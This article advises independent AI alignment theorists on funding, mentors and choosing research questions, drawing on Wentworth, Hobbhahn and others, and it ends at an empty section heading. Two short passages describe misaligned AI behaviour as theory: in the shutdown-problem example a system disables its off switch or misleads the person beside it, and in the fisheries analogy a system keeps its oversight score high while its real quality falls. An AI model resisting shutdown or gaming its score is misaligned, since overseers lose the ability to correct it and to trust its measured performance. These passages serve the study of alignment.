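# Working alone on alignment theory: advice to independent researchers and what happened to those who tried

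## Who independent alignment theorists are and how they are paid

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Alignment theory, also called conceptual research, relies on argument, definition and mathematics. Theorists ask what it would mean for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions a capable system would stay under human control, and try to prove or refute the answers. Some theorists work independently, which means they set their own research agenda without direction from an employer or supervisor. They live on grants or savings. Much of their work appears on LessWrong, a public forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

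The shutdown problem is a typical question in alignment theory. Suppose an AI system has an off switch and always takes the action with the highest expected score under a fixed scoring of outcomes. If p is the probability that somebody presses the switch, S the score for being switched off and W the score for carrying on working, the expected score is pS + (1 − p)W. If W is larger than S, lowering p raises the expected score, so the system has an incentive to disable the switch or mislead the person beside it. If S is larger, it has an incentive to provoke a shutdown. Setting S equal to W removes both incentives, but the expected score then no longer depends on p, so the system has no incentive to keep the switch working either. Researchers have not agreed on whether goals can be specified so that a capable system does useful work and still leaves the switch to people, and anyone can work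 on the question with pencil and paper.

Researchers often call alignment preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature. It means that people in the field do not yet share problems, methods or standards of success. People outside institutions saw this as an opportunity. Alignment theory had no settled curriculum and needed no equipment, so newcomers could start without the years of coursework and access to an accelerator that particle physics requires. A doctorate also counts for less in a field where people don't agree on what someone with one should know.

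OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* conceded that outsiders struggle to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing, but held that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI wanted conceptual work done outside the labs partly because ideas that never relied on today's methods keep their value if those methods fail. But where people share no standard of success, neither researchers nor their funders can easily tell whether a year's work was worthwhile.

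### What an institution supplies unasked

People in a university department or company laboratory get several things without asking. Someone working alone must find a substitute for each or do without.

| An institution supplies | What it does for the work | What a solo researcher can try instead |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor | Steers the choice of question and vetoes hopeless ones | A mentor who answers occasional messages; a written plan |
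| Colleagues | Catch mistakes within days, in conversation | Forum comments, regular calls, a shared office |
| Deadlines | Force a decision to finish or to drop a line of work | Milestones: results or decisions, each with a date set beforehand, by which to judge progress |
| Reviewers | Read the finished work and object to it | Readers recruited before posting |
| A salary | Continues through a bad year | Grants, savings, part-time work |
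| A credential | Gives strangers a reason to look | A public body of writing |

Lacking a credential makes it harder to get funding as well as attention. Grantmakers care about legibility, meaning how easily a funder or reader can see that a plan and its author are sound. An unknown person with an unfamiliar question starts with very little of it. John Wentworth, an independent theorist, wrote a guide in 2021 that addresses this problem in grant applications.

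Without a supervisor or colleagues to object, a researcher can gradually drift away from the problem they meant to address without noticing. Someone working on the shutdown problem, for example, might simplify it until they can prove a theorem, perhaps by assuming that the system cannot touch the switch. They prove the theorem, generalise it, and after eight months have an elegant theory that covers only systems that could never have caused the problem. Each step seemed reasonable at the time, but a colleague would have asked in the third week how much of the original problem remained under that assumption. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn asked whether people should accept this risk at all.

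### Living on grants

An individual applies for a grant by submitting a research question, a plan, a duration and a budget. Most of the budget covers the applicant's own living costs. Evaluators read the application and may ask for references. If they approve it, the funder, or a charity acting for it, signs an agreement with the applicant and sends the money in one payment or in instalments. The grantee then does the work and reports on it.

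The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017, has paid many independent alignment researchers. In its early years it took applications in rounds. One call from that period, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, invited individuals to apply for grants of more than $10,000 and less than about $100,000 to spend a few months on an open problem in alignment and produce some blog posts or videos. Around 2021 the fund moved to rolling applications, and *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* gave a grant range of $1,000 to $500,000.

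Wentworth lived on roughly $90,000 a year in 2021, and a researcher who posts as rmoehn lived on $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, in 2019. These are the two figures on record for individuals, and neither is a guide to pay in 2026. According to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, worth just under $35 million in total. The average across grants of every kind was about $42,000, which is less than six months at Wentworth's rate.

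A grant is also worth less than a salary of the same size, because the grantee is usually self-employed. In the United States, a self-employed person pays both halves of the payroll taxes that an employee splits with an employer, about 15% of earnings instead of 7.65%. They also buy their own health and disability insurance, save for retirement without an employer's contribution, and normally cannot claim unemployment benefit when the grant ends. Grantees in Sweden and Brazil report that research stipends there are exempt from income tax under certain conditions. In Sweden, one condition is that the funder pays the whole sum at once. Elsewhere, a lump sum can raise the tax bill. One American grantee, who received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year, kept the bill reasonable only by using accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it.

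A first grant does not guarantee a second. Funders often make first grants as trials, and a trial can be worth paying for even if the person has only a one in five chance of proving outstanding, so most people on such trials should not count on renewal. Winning one grant may be good evidence of winning another, since the applicant now has a year of relevant work and better contacts, but this argument is more convincing after a fifth grant than after a first.

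The LTFF's own income also varies. At the end of 2022, after money for this kind of work had shrunk, its managers adopted a higher bar, which would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. One person who applied that spring waited about four months without hearing anything.

Independent researchers watch their runway, the time they can work before their money runs out. Someone with $30,000 who spends $3,000 a month has ten months. If a funder takes five months to answer and one more to pay, the next application has to go in by the end of the fourth month, when a theoretical project may not have produced any results. A short runway therefore favours questions that yield presentable results early, even if other questions are more important.

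### Funding in 2026

The LTFF closed in August 2026 and no longer pays anyone through its own application process. In early 2025, *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* listed independent researchers among the people the fund frequently supported. Parikh (2026), the fund's outgoing head, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had work they thought more valuable, and that many of the grants he most wanted to make were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. His examples include grants to individuals, which solo theorists depend on. These took disproportionate staff time and carried disproportionate risk, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the charity.

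The LTFF's old managers are supervising the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, and the rest seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says individuals can apply at any time and gives a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000 as of 2026. Lundin, who runs the fund, has shifted its emphasis towards starting new projects, arguing that the field has plenty of programmes for developing people but too few organisations to absorb the money he expects to arrive. Technical research remains in scope, but a theorist in the third year of the same agenda may fit that emphasis badly. The fund started with about $1 million and aims to raise more. Lundin has promised a first report on its grants before the end of 2026, which should give some idea of how many go to people working alone.

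Most of the LTFF's leftover money was to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share applications and split the cost of the ones they like. Habryka launched it in July 2026 and expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with a new round every three months (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Individuals can apply from most countries. If their work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives the donation and passes it on.

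Savings matter because grants can take months to arrive. The first round closed on August 22, 2026, with recommendations due around October 22. Someone who applied a day late would wait until about January 22, 2027 for an answer and up to a month longer for the money. Some donors give chosen individuals a budget for making grants immediately. Habryka hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will get part of their money this way within two weeks, but he warned that such grants would be scarce at first. His organisation also runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a solo theorist may now rely on the same small team for both readers and income.

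Manifund, another platform, gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who each decide where their money goes. Its public ledger, *Where regrantors give*, lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million for the cycle from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, an average of under $14,000. The largest sums went to organisations: $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney. Most of the technical projects are empirical. A few appear from their titles to be theory, including "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", which received $40,000 in November 2025, and a team's work on acausal interactions, a topic in decision theory, which received $80,000 in all.

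A regrantor who intends to fund individuals may not end up doing so. In December 2025 the regrantor Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half his remaining budget, to the organisation behind LessWrong, though he noted that he had wanted to spend the money on individuals studying scheming (covert pursuit of hidden goals by AI systems).

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and philanthropists as partners, gives much larger grants. In 2025 they ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between teams and single researchers.

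The rules on affiliation were less clear. The same document required a lead applicant to hold an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students as leads. Yet its later answers welcomed independent researchers and explained that the fund would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. These researchers would also need evidence of having delivered work in the field. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the fund paid monthly in arrears against milestone reports, with an advance only in exceptional cases. This would be harder for a researcher with little savings to manage than for a university.

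The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, fewer than one applicant in thirteen. On its page for *The Alignment Project*, the institute says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely and points to further academic grants instead. Small open programmes have not been easier to win. *ACX Grants Results 2025*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports 42 awards from 654 applications, across many subjects besides AI.

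Much of the newer money is for people who want to found or join an organisation. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, accepts individuals in an open call for field-building projects, but its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes the programme as not primarily for direct research. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* publicised Coefficient Giving's offer to founders of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. It also publicised a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute that hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. The institute may matter more to theorists, since some who would once have needed a grant could now apply for a job.

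Far more funding may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. But Chen, a Manifund regrantor, worries about how much of the field's funding depends on the value of AI companies. He suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the two large donors named for the first Lightcone Commons round, are heavily exposed to it. One person he consulted guessed there was at least a one in ten chance that the leading companies' value or revenue would fall drastically, by something like 80%, within two years.

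## Wentworth's guide of 2021: choosing a question and explaining the choice

John Wentworth wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) when alignment funders had more money than good projects. The guide was for people who already had broad technical training and wanted to set their own agenda. Wentworth had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things for a year and received his first grant in late 2019. The LTFF had funded him and he knew some of its decision-makers, but he called his account of their thinking speculative.

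Wentworth argues that alignment suits independent researchers because nobody yet has the right frames for it. A frame is a choice of what to treat as basic in a problem, what to ask about it and which mathematics to use. Employees mostly work within their organisation's frames, while an independent researcher can start from different ones. New frames need a great deal of explaining. Wentworth quotes Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to describe light. An alignment theorist likewise has to explain why they chose their problem and tools before anyone will engage with the results or pay for them.

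This is a good argument that the field needs people with unusual frames, but a weaker one that they have to work alone, since a tolerant employer could also hire them. In May 2022, Wentworth gave a reason that depended more on the circumstances of the time, in an interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said most of the substantive work was then best suited to independent research, because academics drifted towards whatever was easy to publish and the few alignment organisations were either dormant or not attempting the core problems. He expected the advantage of independence to shrink as the field came to agree on its questions. Someone choosing today therefore has reason to check whether an organisation already works on their question, which was much less likely in 2021.

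### The Hamming questions and the bottom line

In Wentworth's experience, newcomers most often go wrong because they have no idea what is holding alignment back or how their work would help. His remedy is a series of questions from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who put them to the chemists he ate lunch with. Hamming first asked what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which important problems they were working on, and later still he asked why they were working on anything else.

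Wentworth turned Hamming's question into two: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how are you going to solve them? A chemist could have satisfied Hamming by naming an important problem they had started on, but Wentworth also wants applicants to explain how their work would lead to a solution. An applicant who writes "I will study how neural networks represent goals" has only named an activity, and still has to explain what anybody could do with the findings that they can't do now.

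Wentworth guesses that a large majority of people who can give clear answers to both questions get funding. Nobody has checked this. One reader said the advice seemed about right, but wanted a review by someone who had used the guide to get started, or by a funder or senior researcher who had seen it influence newcomers.

People can easily answer the Hamming questions dishonestly without noticing. For example, someone might pick a question because it resembles their thesis, then find reasons why it is the most important problem in alignment. Readers of LessWrong know Wentworth's warning against this as "the bottom line". The quality of a choice depends on the process that led to it, and on whatever kept the person going when they might really have changed course, so arguments they make for it afterwards don't improve it.

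Suppose one question in ten is worth a year's work, and a researcher picks one because it resembles their thesis, which has nothing to do with its worth. The chance that they picked well is 10%, and writing three persuasive pages about the question doesn't change that. Now suppose they first take the question to a sceptical friend and will drop it if the friend is unconvinced. If the friend is convinced by 80% of good questions and 20% of bad ones, a question that convinces the friend is good with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A researcher who would carry on whatever the friend thought still ends up with a good question only 10% of the time.

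A funder sees only the three pages and has to guess at the process behind them. Wentworth therefore tells applicants to describe how they actually arrived at the idea, including their hunches, without trying to formalise everything or research every claim exhaustively.

### Using knowledge that others lack

Wentworth quotes with approval a remark by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who try to go where nobody has gone end up in the most obvious place. To avoid this, Wentworth tells people to use their Pareto frontier. A person is on the Pareto frontier for a set of skills if nobody else is better at all of them. Someone who will never be a leading economist or a leading alignment theorist may still know more economics than the theorists and more about alignment than the economists. Wentworth advises people whose idea needs only programming, some machine learning and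 familiarity with the usual blogs to write it up, but to expect that somebody has already had it.

Wentworth has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he described an example from economics to AXRP. Alignment theorists often cite coherence theorems, which are supposed to show that a system must be an expected utility maximiser if nobody can drain money from it through a series of trades. Such a maximiser follows a fixed scoring of outcomes, as the system in the shutdown problem does. Economists hold that nobody can reliably drain money from an efficient financial market, so a market ought to have such a scoring too. Wentworth looked for it and found a result in economics which shows that even an ideal market may have none. The theorems rest on an unstated assumption that a system's preferences don't depend on how it reached its present position,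 which is false for markets.

An example with two traders shows why (the numbers are again invented). One always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one-third in Google, and the other does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, they have the same total amount invested in each company, so the shares exchange one for one. If earlier trades have left the first trader with nearly all the wealth, about twice as much is invested in Apple, so an Apple share costs about two Google shares. The market's prices therefore depend on its history, even when the shares it holds are the same. Someone who had read only the alignment literature might have accepted the theorems without question.

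A reader pointed out that rarity alone doesn't make knowledge worth acquiring, since fewer alignment researchers know geology than economics, yet economics is surely more useful for a theory of agents. Wentworth replied that people should start from the problem by proposing a solution, working out how it would fail, proposing a repair and repeating. If they study whatever they find they need, their knowledge will differ enough from their colleagues' without their aiming for it. Anyone who ends up studying only machine learning probably hasn't taken the exercise very far, and should branch out.

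The guide assumes roughly graduate-level technical knowledge, but not a doctorate. One reader, in the seventh year of a PhD with little bearing on alignment, said that doctoral programmes broaden students' knowledge for a year or so before making them specialise. He advised treating only the first couple of years as preparation.

### Three routes to legibility

Even a well-chosen question brings in no money until a funder can see that it is well chosen. Wentworth passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, then an LTFF manager, of how successful applicants achieved this. An applicant usually needed one of the following:

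- an application that itself made clear they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy;
- a reference from somebody the managers knew and trusted;
- public writing, such as LessWrong posts or comments, that showed the same understanding and strategy.

Newcomers should expect to rely on public writing. They rarely know anyone who could vouch for them, and few people manage to explain an unfamiliar strategy in an application form, partly because applicants imitate academic proposals. Habryka would have preferred something like an email telling him what they planned to do. Writing in public also makes the other routes easier over time, because it brings acquaintances who may later act as referees, and readers' questions show which parts of an explanation don't work. Wentworth says that once the posts exist, the application takes about a day.

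Wentworth says a post should explain which problems the writer thinks are central and why, where their intuitions come from, what they conjecture, and what success would look like. Theorists should also sketch an experiment that could provide evidence for or against their ideas. He recommends putting examples before the general statement, because even technically trained readers skip dense mathematics.

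Public writing favors people who explain well, and they are not always good at reasoning. Wentworth told AXRP that much of his success came from being able to explain his ideas, and that he would like people to work full-time on writing up other researchers' findings. Publishing is also a problem for some theorists who believe that a good idea about alignment could help companies build more capable systems, because they are least willing to show funders their best work.

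### From the Hamming questions to one page

A hypothetical fisheries ecologist wants to work on alignment theory. Her first answer to the Hamming questions is that alignment is important and that ecology has much to teach it, which gives no route to a solution. She tries again and lists problems that several alignment plans depend on solving. One is that people can correct an AI system only if they notice it going wrong, and for that they usually rely on a score, such as how often users approve of its answers.

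Unlike most theorists, she knows how catches can mislead fisheries managers. Managers often estimate the number of fish from the catch per day at sea, but boats go where fish gather in shoals, so catches stay high while the stock collapses. Ecologists describe this with the formula I = qNᵇ, where I is the catch per day, q a constant, N the number of fish and b a number that is below 1 when catches fall more slowly than the stock. If b is 0.5 and the stock drops to a quarter of its size, catches only halve.

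She uses N for how well an AI system does what its overseers want and I for the score they see. If they know that b lies between 0.5 and 1, they can infer from a halved score that the true quality has fallen to between a quarter and a half of its starting value. But unlike fish, which don't try to keep catches high, a capable AI system might learn to keep its score high. In that case b could be close to zero, and the overseers would learn almost nothing from the score.

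She now has a single question: when a system can influence its own score, under what conditions can overseers be sure that b stays above some minimum? She finds plenty of earlier work on measures that become unreliable once people optimise for them, but suppose she finds little on how quickly they fail. She then applies the bottom-line test. She was drawn to the question because she knows fisheries, which is no evidence that the question matters. So she decides in advance to drop it if, after a month, the only conditions she has found amount to assuming that the system cannot affect its score.

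She opens her page with the collapsing fish stock, then gives the formula, the question and the alignment plans that an answer would help. She admits how she came to the idea and names the result that would make her stop. She ends with an experiment in which a small model learns to get high scores from an automated scorer while she separately measures the quality of its work. A funder could read the page in five minutes and know what to object to.

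### Objections from readers

Wentworth dismissed the objection that minor contributions matter too, saying that his readers would not be aiming for them. Steven Byrnes, who had become a grant-funded independent researcher, replied that he had aimed for minor contributions. He took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, hoping eventually to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk once but couldn't find a second audience. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ones in his spare time for about a year, then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him but told him what was missing. The application circulated, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later.

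Byrnes accepted the Hamming questions as a test for people seeking full-time funding and objected only to imposing them on beginners, who can't be expected to have a model of the field yet. Wentworth added part of Byrnes's comment to the guide and said clear answers were nearly sufficient for a grant but not necessary. This seems right, since a person can start with modest aims and still have to answer both questions before giving up a salary.

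Another reader worried about people who long to be independent researchers, as he once had. An enthusiastic guide could tempt them to quit without enough savings, or to sacrifice a career that would be hard to resume. One way to avoid this is to keep an ordinary job until another income is lined up, as Byrnes did, though he warned that some jobs leave no energy for research. Wentworth had also researched and posted before he resigned, and he recommended easing in, but he closed the guide by calling independent research an awesome job. The guide includes no account from anyone who tried it and had to return to ordinary work.

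A reader who favoured academia and industry disagreed with the whole approach. He argued that if alignment lacks shared standards, researchers should create them by solving concrete technical problems on which others can measure progress. Otherwise the field could spend years on research agendas and attract few established scientists, some of whom already stay away because they can't tell what counts as progress. He added that research intuition develops slowly without supervision, and suggested finding a good supervisor in a neighbouring field who would tolerate work on alignment.

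Measurable problems help only if the measurements track what matters. In the discussion under Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), one participant compared alignment with cancer research, where clinical trials eventually expose useless work. Alignment has no such check, so a field full of measurable but irrelevant results could start judging everyone by standards that those results meet. Wentworth's own practice falls between the two positions. In 2022 he was mentoring a team that proposed definitions of modularity, roughly how far a system consists of separate parts, and tested them on real neural networks. The theorists kept revising the definitions as they failed, so they got more feedback than most theorists do. The academic's point about supervision is harder to answer, and Wentworth later came close to conceding it.

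### How long a trial should last

One reader had just handed in his notice and had enough money to live on for about three years. He had a bachelor's degree in AI and wanted to find out as quickly as possible whether he was suited to the work. He proposed to spend eight weeks trying to solve a problem, write up the results and apply for a grant. He asked how long he would need to bring the chance of a mistaken rejection below 10%.

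Wentworth thought eight weeks was a bit short for doing anything at all, given the time it takes to get started, and suggested 12 to 16. He also told readers that writing up their process would protect them from a mistaken rejection better than writing up their results would. He gave no estimate of the error rate.

Eight weeks is a normal length for a supervised programme. Asya Bergal, an LTFF manager, described SERI MATS, which the fund supported in 2022, as an eight-week training programme that paired promising researchers with mentors. A mentor can suggest a question in the first week and rule out hopeless approaches. Someone working alone might spend four weeks reading and choosing a question. That would leave four weeks of an eight-week trial for the work they want to test, compared with eight to twelve weeks of Wentworth's 12 to 16.

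After 16 weeks a person may know whether they can find a question, stay with it and explain it to a stranger, but probably not whether the theory is any good. Another respondent proposed a much quicker first test, in which the reader skims a range of research agendas and judges which look most promising and where they could contribute most. The respondent thought that a reader to whom they all looked the same probably lacked the judgement that independent work requires every day.

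Someone planning a trial also needs enough money to cover the wait for a funding decision. A person who spends $3,000 a month, works for 16 weeks and then waits four months for a decision, as one LTFF applicant did in 2023, needs about $23,000.

### What has changed since 2021

Several parts of the guide depended on funding being plentiful, or as Wentworth put it, "nowadays, we have money". He told postgraduates and adjunct professors that they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers. He expected grant decisions in about a month and described a fund that complained of having too few good projects. He was also confident, because of this abundance, that clear answers to the Hamming questions would usually win a grant. He told readers planning a trial that he and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grants, would rank applications very differently but agree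 on which deserved funding. With so much money available, it made sense to fund any project if somebody could plausibly explain how it might help.

In July 2023 Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, mostly from conversations with grantmakers, that they could no longer fund everything they found promising. Grants for learning the field made much less sense when money was short, and he suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less. One reader calculated that in 2022 the LTFF had made 135 AI safety grants averaging $38,000, while Open Philanthropy had made 53 averaging about $1.3 million. If a small grant takes nearly as much work to assess as a large one, a funder short of staff will prefer to fund organisations. Another reader thought the real division was between applicants whom grantmakers already knew and those they didn't, which makes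 legibility more important when money is tight.

More funding has become available since then. The UK AI Security Institute puts total support for its Alignment Project at £27 million, and OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million. But the project asks independent researchers for evidence of work they have already delivered, which a newcomer with a good page and three posts would struggle to supply. The advice on choosing and explaining a question still holds, but newcomers who follow it can no longer expect a quick first grant.

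By 2022 Wentworth no longer worked entirely alone. He told AXRP that year that shared offices in Berkeley were hugely valuable to him, and he was training an apprentice. While they were doing mathematics together, he asked the apprentice to sketch the mental picture that went with what he had just written, and the apprentice had none. They practised, and within a week or two Wentworth saw a marked improvement. He thought that many of the skills of theoretical research were hard to put into words but that people could pick them up by working closely with someone who had them, an opportunity that a beginner working alone from the guide does not have.

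In his latest annual plan, *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) writes "we" throughout and still concentrates on natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries of the world are useful to any observer. In a box of gas, for example, nearly all detail about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the energy, the number of particles and the volume still help, whether the observer is a human or a superintelligence. He works on natural abstraction because many different plans for alignment get stuck on it. This standard is stricter than the first Hamming question, because a problem that matters to only one plan stops mattering if that plan fails.

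One commenter on Wentworth's 2025 plan saw little progress relative to Wentworth's own expectations, but had not followed the details since mid-2024. The commenter thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and would rather he studied particular concepts closely and generalised slowly.

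## Hobbhahn's advice of 2022: whether to work alone and how to set milestones

When Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022), he had been doing independent safety research alongside a PhD for about a year and was about to take six months away from the PhD to do it full-time. The LTFF also gave him a nine-month stipend for independent work, according to the ARM Fund's list of past LTFF grants. He had enjoyed working this way, but he had talked to many people who were considering it and worried that a bad first attempt would put some of them off the field. Wentworth had explained how to start, but Hobbhahn wanted people to check first that they had a good reason to work independently.

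### The paradox and five exceptions

Somebody working alone has to set an agenda, do competent research, keep going without supervision, and notice when their own results are wrong. Hobbhahn observed that organisations often want to hire people who can do all of this. People who can't do it yet will probably work badly or slowly on their own, unless they find a mentor or have exceptional talent. On the face of it, people who could work alone have better options, and everybody else shouldn't try.

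Some anecdotal evidence supports the first half of the paradox. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding the concepts a neural network uses.

The argument assumes that organisations have enough vacancies, that they want the research the person wants to do, and that they offer terms the person would accept. Hobbhahn lists five situations in which working alone can still make sense:

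- Someone who already has research experience, such as a PhD student in another subject, takes on a side project or fills a gap between jobs. He thinks this is the clearest case for projects of less than a year.
- Someone has an agenda that no existing group treats as a priority, and can convince a funder that it deserves support.
- Someone doesn't want a full-time job, perhaps because of their family.
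- Organisations have too few positions for the people who could fill them. He hoped this would be temporary.
- Someone values independence itself, for instance because they want complete freedom or want to live in a particular place. One reader had worked independently because he wouldn't move city and few organisations hired remote staff.

An agenda that nobody else pursues is the only item on this list that gives the field a reason to want people working alone. The other items mostly explain why working alone might suit a particular person. This exception is also the hardest to claim honestly, since a question may be neglected because nobody has thought of it or because several people have thought of it and given up.

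Hobbhahn's check is whether a funder finds the agenda convincing. Wentworth, his main example, passed easily. Four evaluators gave his application for $35,000 the maximum possible score (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). Ordinary approval is a much weaker signal, since the LTFF accepted 37% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and half of those that passed a quick first screening (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Hobbhahn also thinks people with a new agenda should eventually start mentoring, because an agenda that merits funding probably deserves more than one person's time. Wentworth had already done so at SERI MATS.

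By 2023 Hobbhahn had founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and was less enthusiastic about independent work. He now called it a temporary solution that suited few people. He argued that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and he thought teams were more productive. He admitted that he was biased because he had just started an organisation.

### Research or building skills

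Hobbhahn first asks anyone considering independent work whether they want to do research or build skills. Building skills is meant to make the researcher more capable and, unlike research, doesn't have to produce new knowledge. People who asked for his advice often realised during the conversation that they mainly wanted to understand and replicate existing work. He would point them to a published curriculum, which they could follow alone or with others.

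One reader had confused the two aims. They tried to do something entirely original, but lacked the background to know what was new or which parts would be hard. They learned a lot from the attempt, but it discouraged them so much that they put off further work for a long time.

Instead of replicating an experiment, a theorist can prove a known theorem again without looking at the original proof, or rewrite a difficult argument so that a newcomer can follow it. Another reader recommended this kind of rewriting, partly because people forget most of what they read unless they write about it. Applicants should state in the grant application whether they plan to build skills or produce a new theory, because six months that end in a clear explanation of somebody else's theory are a success only if they proposed the first.

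### The case for a mentor

Richard Ngo writes in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that alignment has too few mentors. He advises people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. That may mean joining a professor's lab in another field, if the professor would be happy to supervise work relevant to alignment. He accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, but advises anyone who tries to choose research that gives fast feedback.

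That advice counts against most alignment theory. Ngo sees many junior researchers who want to do conceptual research, and he tells them to assume it is useless until they turn it into code or a theorem themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, the study of how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. He also thinks success is even more heavy-tailed in theoretical work than in the rest of alignment research, meaning that a few results account for most of the value and a typical project achieves little.

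*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, recommends a doctorate to people who want to become research leads who can generate research ideas and pick out the good ones. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI after his own PhD. He argues that testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. At six months per idea, someone who tests one at a time gets through six in three years, while a student who takes an idea to a supervisor 50 times a year gets opinions on 150, along with the reasoning behind them.

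Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. He concedes that lacking a mentor may do little harm in a field where experiments produce quick results, but expects it to do much more where empirical feedback is slow or missing, as it usually is in theory. Isolation also damages motivation. He points out that even company founders, who are unusually self-motivated, are strongly advised to find a co-founder.

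Hobbhahn would ask anyone planning to work alone whether they already have most of the skills for the project, have thrived before with little accountability, and have a track record. He would also ask who will give them feedback and how much time those people can spare.

A doctorate also has a financial advantage for theorists. Gleave and colleagues say that it more or less guarantees funding for three to five years, and that a student with a hands-off supervisor can work on almost anything. Someone living on six-month grants would have to apply six to ten times to cover the same period. Hobbhahn's good year came while he was a PhD student, so it is better evidence for working independently during a doctorate than for living on grants.

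But the 150 verdicts are only as good as the mentor's judgement, and experienced people in alignment disagree about what is promising. Hobbhahn cites Wentworth as a very good example of an independent with a worthwhile agenda, while Ngo lists Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrate. A student of Ngo's might therefore have learned to avoid the project that four LTFF evaluators gave their highest possible score. A mentor can still catch a false step in a proof or recognise an idea that somebody has already tried, but it is much less clear that a mentor can tell a beginner which unfamiliar agenda will matter.

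### The case for staying outside

Gleave agrees with critics of the PhD that it teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. Many students also have mental health problems, although he has the impression that independent researchers may fare just as badly. It takes about five years to become a research lead, so he thinks a PhD looks like a poor investment for anyone who expects transformative AI within that time.

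Some defenders of independent work argue that institutions pull people away from the problem. In the discussion under *Consider giving money to people, not projects* (2023), someone raised the common belief that most people do worse alignment research alone than in an organisation, and a respondent disagreed. They said that jobs at AI companies had led many former alignment researchers into work that basically just made systems more capable, and that academics often did the same or started chasing prestige. They thought most of the best work came from independents and very small organisations. Someone in the discussion also knew a promising researcher who had joined a lab and was writing a document to convince colleagues of which research was important, instead of doing the research.

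The respondent conceded that many independents never get anywhere and that organisations get more reliable output from their staff. These claims are compatible if results are as heavy-tailed as Ngo believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people work alone for a year. One produces something worth 100 and the rest produce nothing. Another 20 people take jobs, and each produces something worth 4. The independents average 5, so a funder interested in the total should prefer them. But each independent had a 95% chance of producing nothing, and someone deciding whether to quit a job can reasonably give that more weight than a funder would.

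The respondent counted Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center as very small organisations because each then had three or four people. Members of a team that small still have colleagues who can quickly object to a bad idea, so the success of such teams is a good argument for small groups but a much weaker one for working alone.

Employment doesn't prevent drift. A theorist at a company can drift towards its products, and one at a university towards whatever is publishable, while one working alone may lose track of the problem. The choice of where to work depends partly on which kind of drift a particular theorist is more likely to notice and resist.

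### What became of the grants

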